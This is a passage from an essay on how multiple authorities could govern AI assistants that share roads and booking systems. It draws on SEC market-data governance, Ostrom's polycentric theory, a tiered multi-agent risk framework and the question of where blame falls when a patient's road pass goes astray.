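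Competition law requires this kind of active supervision before a state can shield private firms. If road B worked this way, the five providers could draft the rota, but they couldn't use it until a regulator had heard from the sixth company and from drivers without assistants.

Supervision is harder when the regulator tries to change who votes. Investors need to see the best price for a share across all exchanges, so the exchanges have to pool their basic price data and sell it as a combined feed. They also sell faster, more detailed feeds of their own, which gives them a reason to neglect the combined one. Three companies owned most of the exchanges and so had most of the votes on the plans that governed the combined feed.

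In 2020 the SEC ordered the exchanges to write a new plan with three main changes:

1. Outsiders, such as investors and brokers, would get a third of the votes.
2. Exchanges with the same owner would vote as a group, with one vote, or two if they handled more than 15% of trading.
3. The plan's administrator could not be a company that sold its own market data.

The exchanges sued. In *Nasdaq Stock Market LLC v. SEC* (2022), a federal appeals court upheld the second and third changes but struck down the first. The law lets the SEC require self-regulatory organisations to act jointly, and the court held that this power doesn't include giving votes to anyone else. It also threw out the plan the SEC had approved. The SEC ordered another in 2023 and approved it in November 2024, four and a half years after its original order. Under the new plan, outsiders can advise but not vote.

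The exchanges lost on two of the three points but still kept outsiders from voting. The ruling depended on the wording of a statute, so a legislature could avoid the same result for AI assistants by giving users votes in the law that creates the scheme. A regulator may lack the power to add those votes later, and the existing members will have good reason to challenge its authority.

Private enforcement has limits too. FINRA, a private nonprofit that oversees American brokers, tried to expel Alpine Securities through a fast procedure. In 2024 the same appeals court ruled that FINRA probably couldn't do so before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An assistant's provider could make a similar argument if a private operator cut the assistant off from every road and booking site before any public body had reviewed the decision.

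### Several authorities at once

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom argued for much of her career that a shared resource needs neither a private owner nor one central authority. She studied polycentric systems, in which several bodies make decisions independently but take account of one another.

One of her examples in *Governing the Commons* (1990) is the Raymond Basin near Los Angeles, where cities and water companies were pumping out groundwater faster than nature replaced it. Pasadena sued the others in 1937, and the parties then negotiated a settlement that cut nearly everyone's pumping in proportion to past use. A state agency monitored the wells to check that they complied, and a court made the settlement binding and could punish those who broke it.

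The settlement let the biggest existing users keep the most water, and a consortium might divide road B in much the same way. That division was easier to defend for cities supplying their residents than it would be for companies competing for customers.

Ostrom argued that bodies close to a resource know more about it, that different places can try different rules, and that one authority can step in when another fails. The best size for a body also depends on the task. In studies of American policing, she and her colleagues found that small departments often served neighbourhoods at least as well as large ones, while larger units were better at running crime laboratories. By the same reasoning, the residents of one street could set the rota for their shared charger, but the message format their assistants use has to work across many countries.

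Elinor Ostrom didn't think local control was always good. In *Understanding Institutional Diversity* (2005), she notes that some groups never organise, that local elites can take over, and that groups may shut people out unfairly. Larger authorities exist partly to correct these problems. The Raymond Basin also had a few dozen known groundwater pumpers who expected to stay for decades. Users of AI assistants can switch provider in an afternoon, so they have much less reason to build trust with one another.

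### Where each body's reach ends

A body can only govern the assistants it can reach. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) uses this limit to sort AI agents into three tiers, based on the minimum set of rules that any two interacting agents share. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote the analysis for the Australian government.

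| Tier | Common rules | Example on the two roads |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs every agent | A provider sends half of its own users down road A |
| Federated | Several organisations accept a shared framework | Five providers join one scheme |
| Open | No central authority, though some may adopt shared standards | Drivers run their own assistants, which belong to no scheme |

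In the first tier, the organisation can fix a problem by itself. In the second, it depends on the shared framework, and in the third, it depends on public infrastructure and collective action. An organisation can easily mistake its tier. For example, once diners start sending their own assistants, a restaurant controls only its own side of each conversation, but it may still think it controls its whole booking system because it runs the agent that answers customers.

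Reid and colleagues find that no existing actor is responsible for some risks, because neither a single organisation nor a voluntary coalition can deal with them. The tools such an actor would need are also incomplete, including methods for testing many agents together and standards for identifying them. Testing one agent at a time, for example, might well have missed the jam in the commuting game.

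They leave governments to decide whether to step in. They mostly consider agents that organisations run, so applying the tiers to personal assistants extends their work. On a road, a public authority can fill part of the gap because it can check every car, whoever built the assistant inside. Nobody can check all the assistants that deal with one another across the open internet.

Creating more rule-setting bodies won't help much if they don't work together. In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) checked the community around OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, against 64 functions that a working society of agents would need, such as making rules and settling disputes. At most 19% were present in any form, and nothing coordinated them. The list comes from a mid-twentieth-century sociological theory, so the percentage depends on accepting that theory. The lack of coordination is the more useful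 finding for anyone dividing work between rule-setters.

### Whose fault was it?

The main objection to dividing authority is that when something goes wrong, each body can blame another, perhaps sincerely. Suppose a patient has a pass for road B, but her assistant takes her down road A and she misses her appointment. The provider says it followed the operator's list. The operator says the pass never arrived, and the office that issued it says it sent the pass on time. The commission that wrote the rule says it doesn't handle individual cases.

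Dividing the work also creates more places for mistakes. If four bodies each handle a trip correctly 99% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all four get it right only about 96% of the time. With 100 drivers, that is about four errors every morning.

The companies that de Jong and Martens consulted had seen something similar. They warned that trials with many participants tend to get stuck in discussion, and asked for clear, undivided responsibilities. They also said that privacy law had made it almost impossible to measure the effect of SOCRATES 2.0 on individual drivers. So separating records to protect a patient's privacy can also make it harder to find out who failed her.

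The operator could be the body that has to answer to the patient for the missed appointment. It could give her priority the next morning and pay any fixed compensation without waiting to find out who was at fault. Whenever a body passed on an instruction, it would keep a receipt showing the time and the pass number but not the medical reason. An adjudicator could then find where the pass got lost without learning why she needed it.

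That works for mistakes, but not for complaints about the rule itself. If the nurse thinks early shifts should count as a need, the operator can't help her, and the commission must not be able to send her back. The law should state which body decides each question and require it to publish its reasons under its own name.

If a single body set the rules, like Resy in the steakhouse case, it would be clearer whom to blame for mistakes, but that body could also hide them more easily. A separate adjudicator with access to its records is therefore worth the extra complication. A second operator for the same road needs a better justification, because it adds another handover where a pass can get lost.
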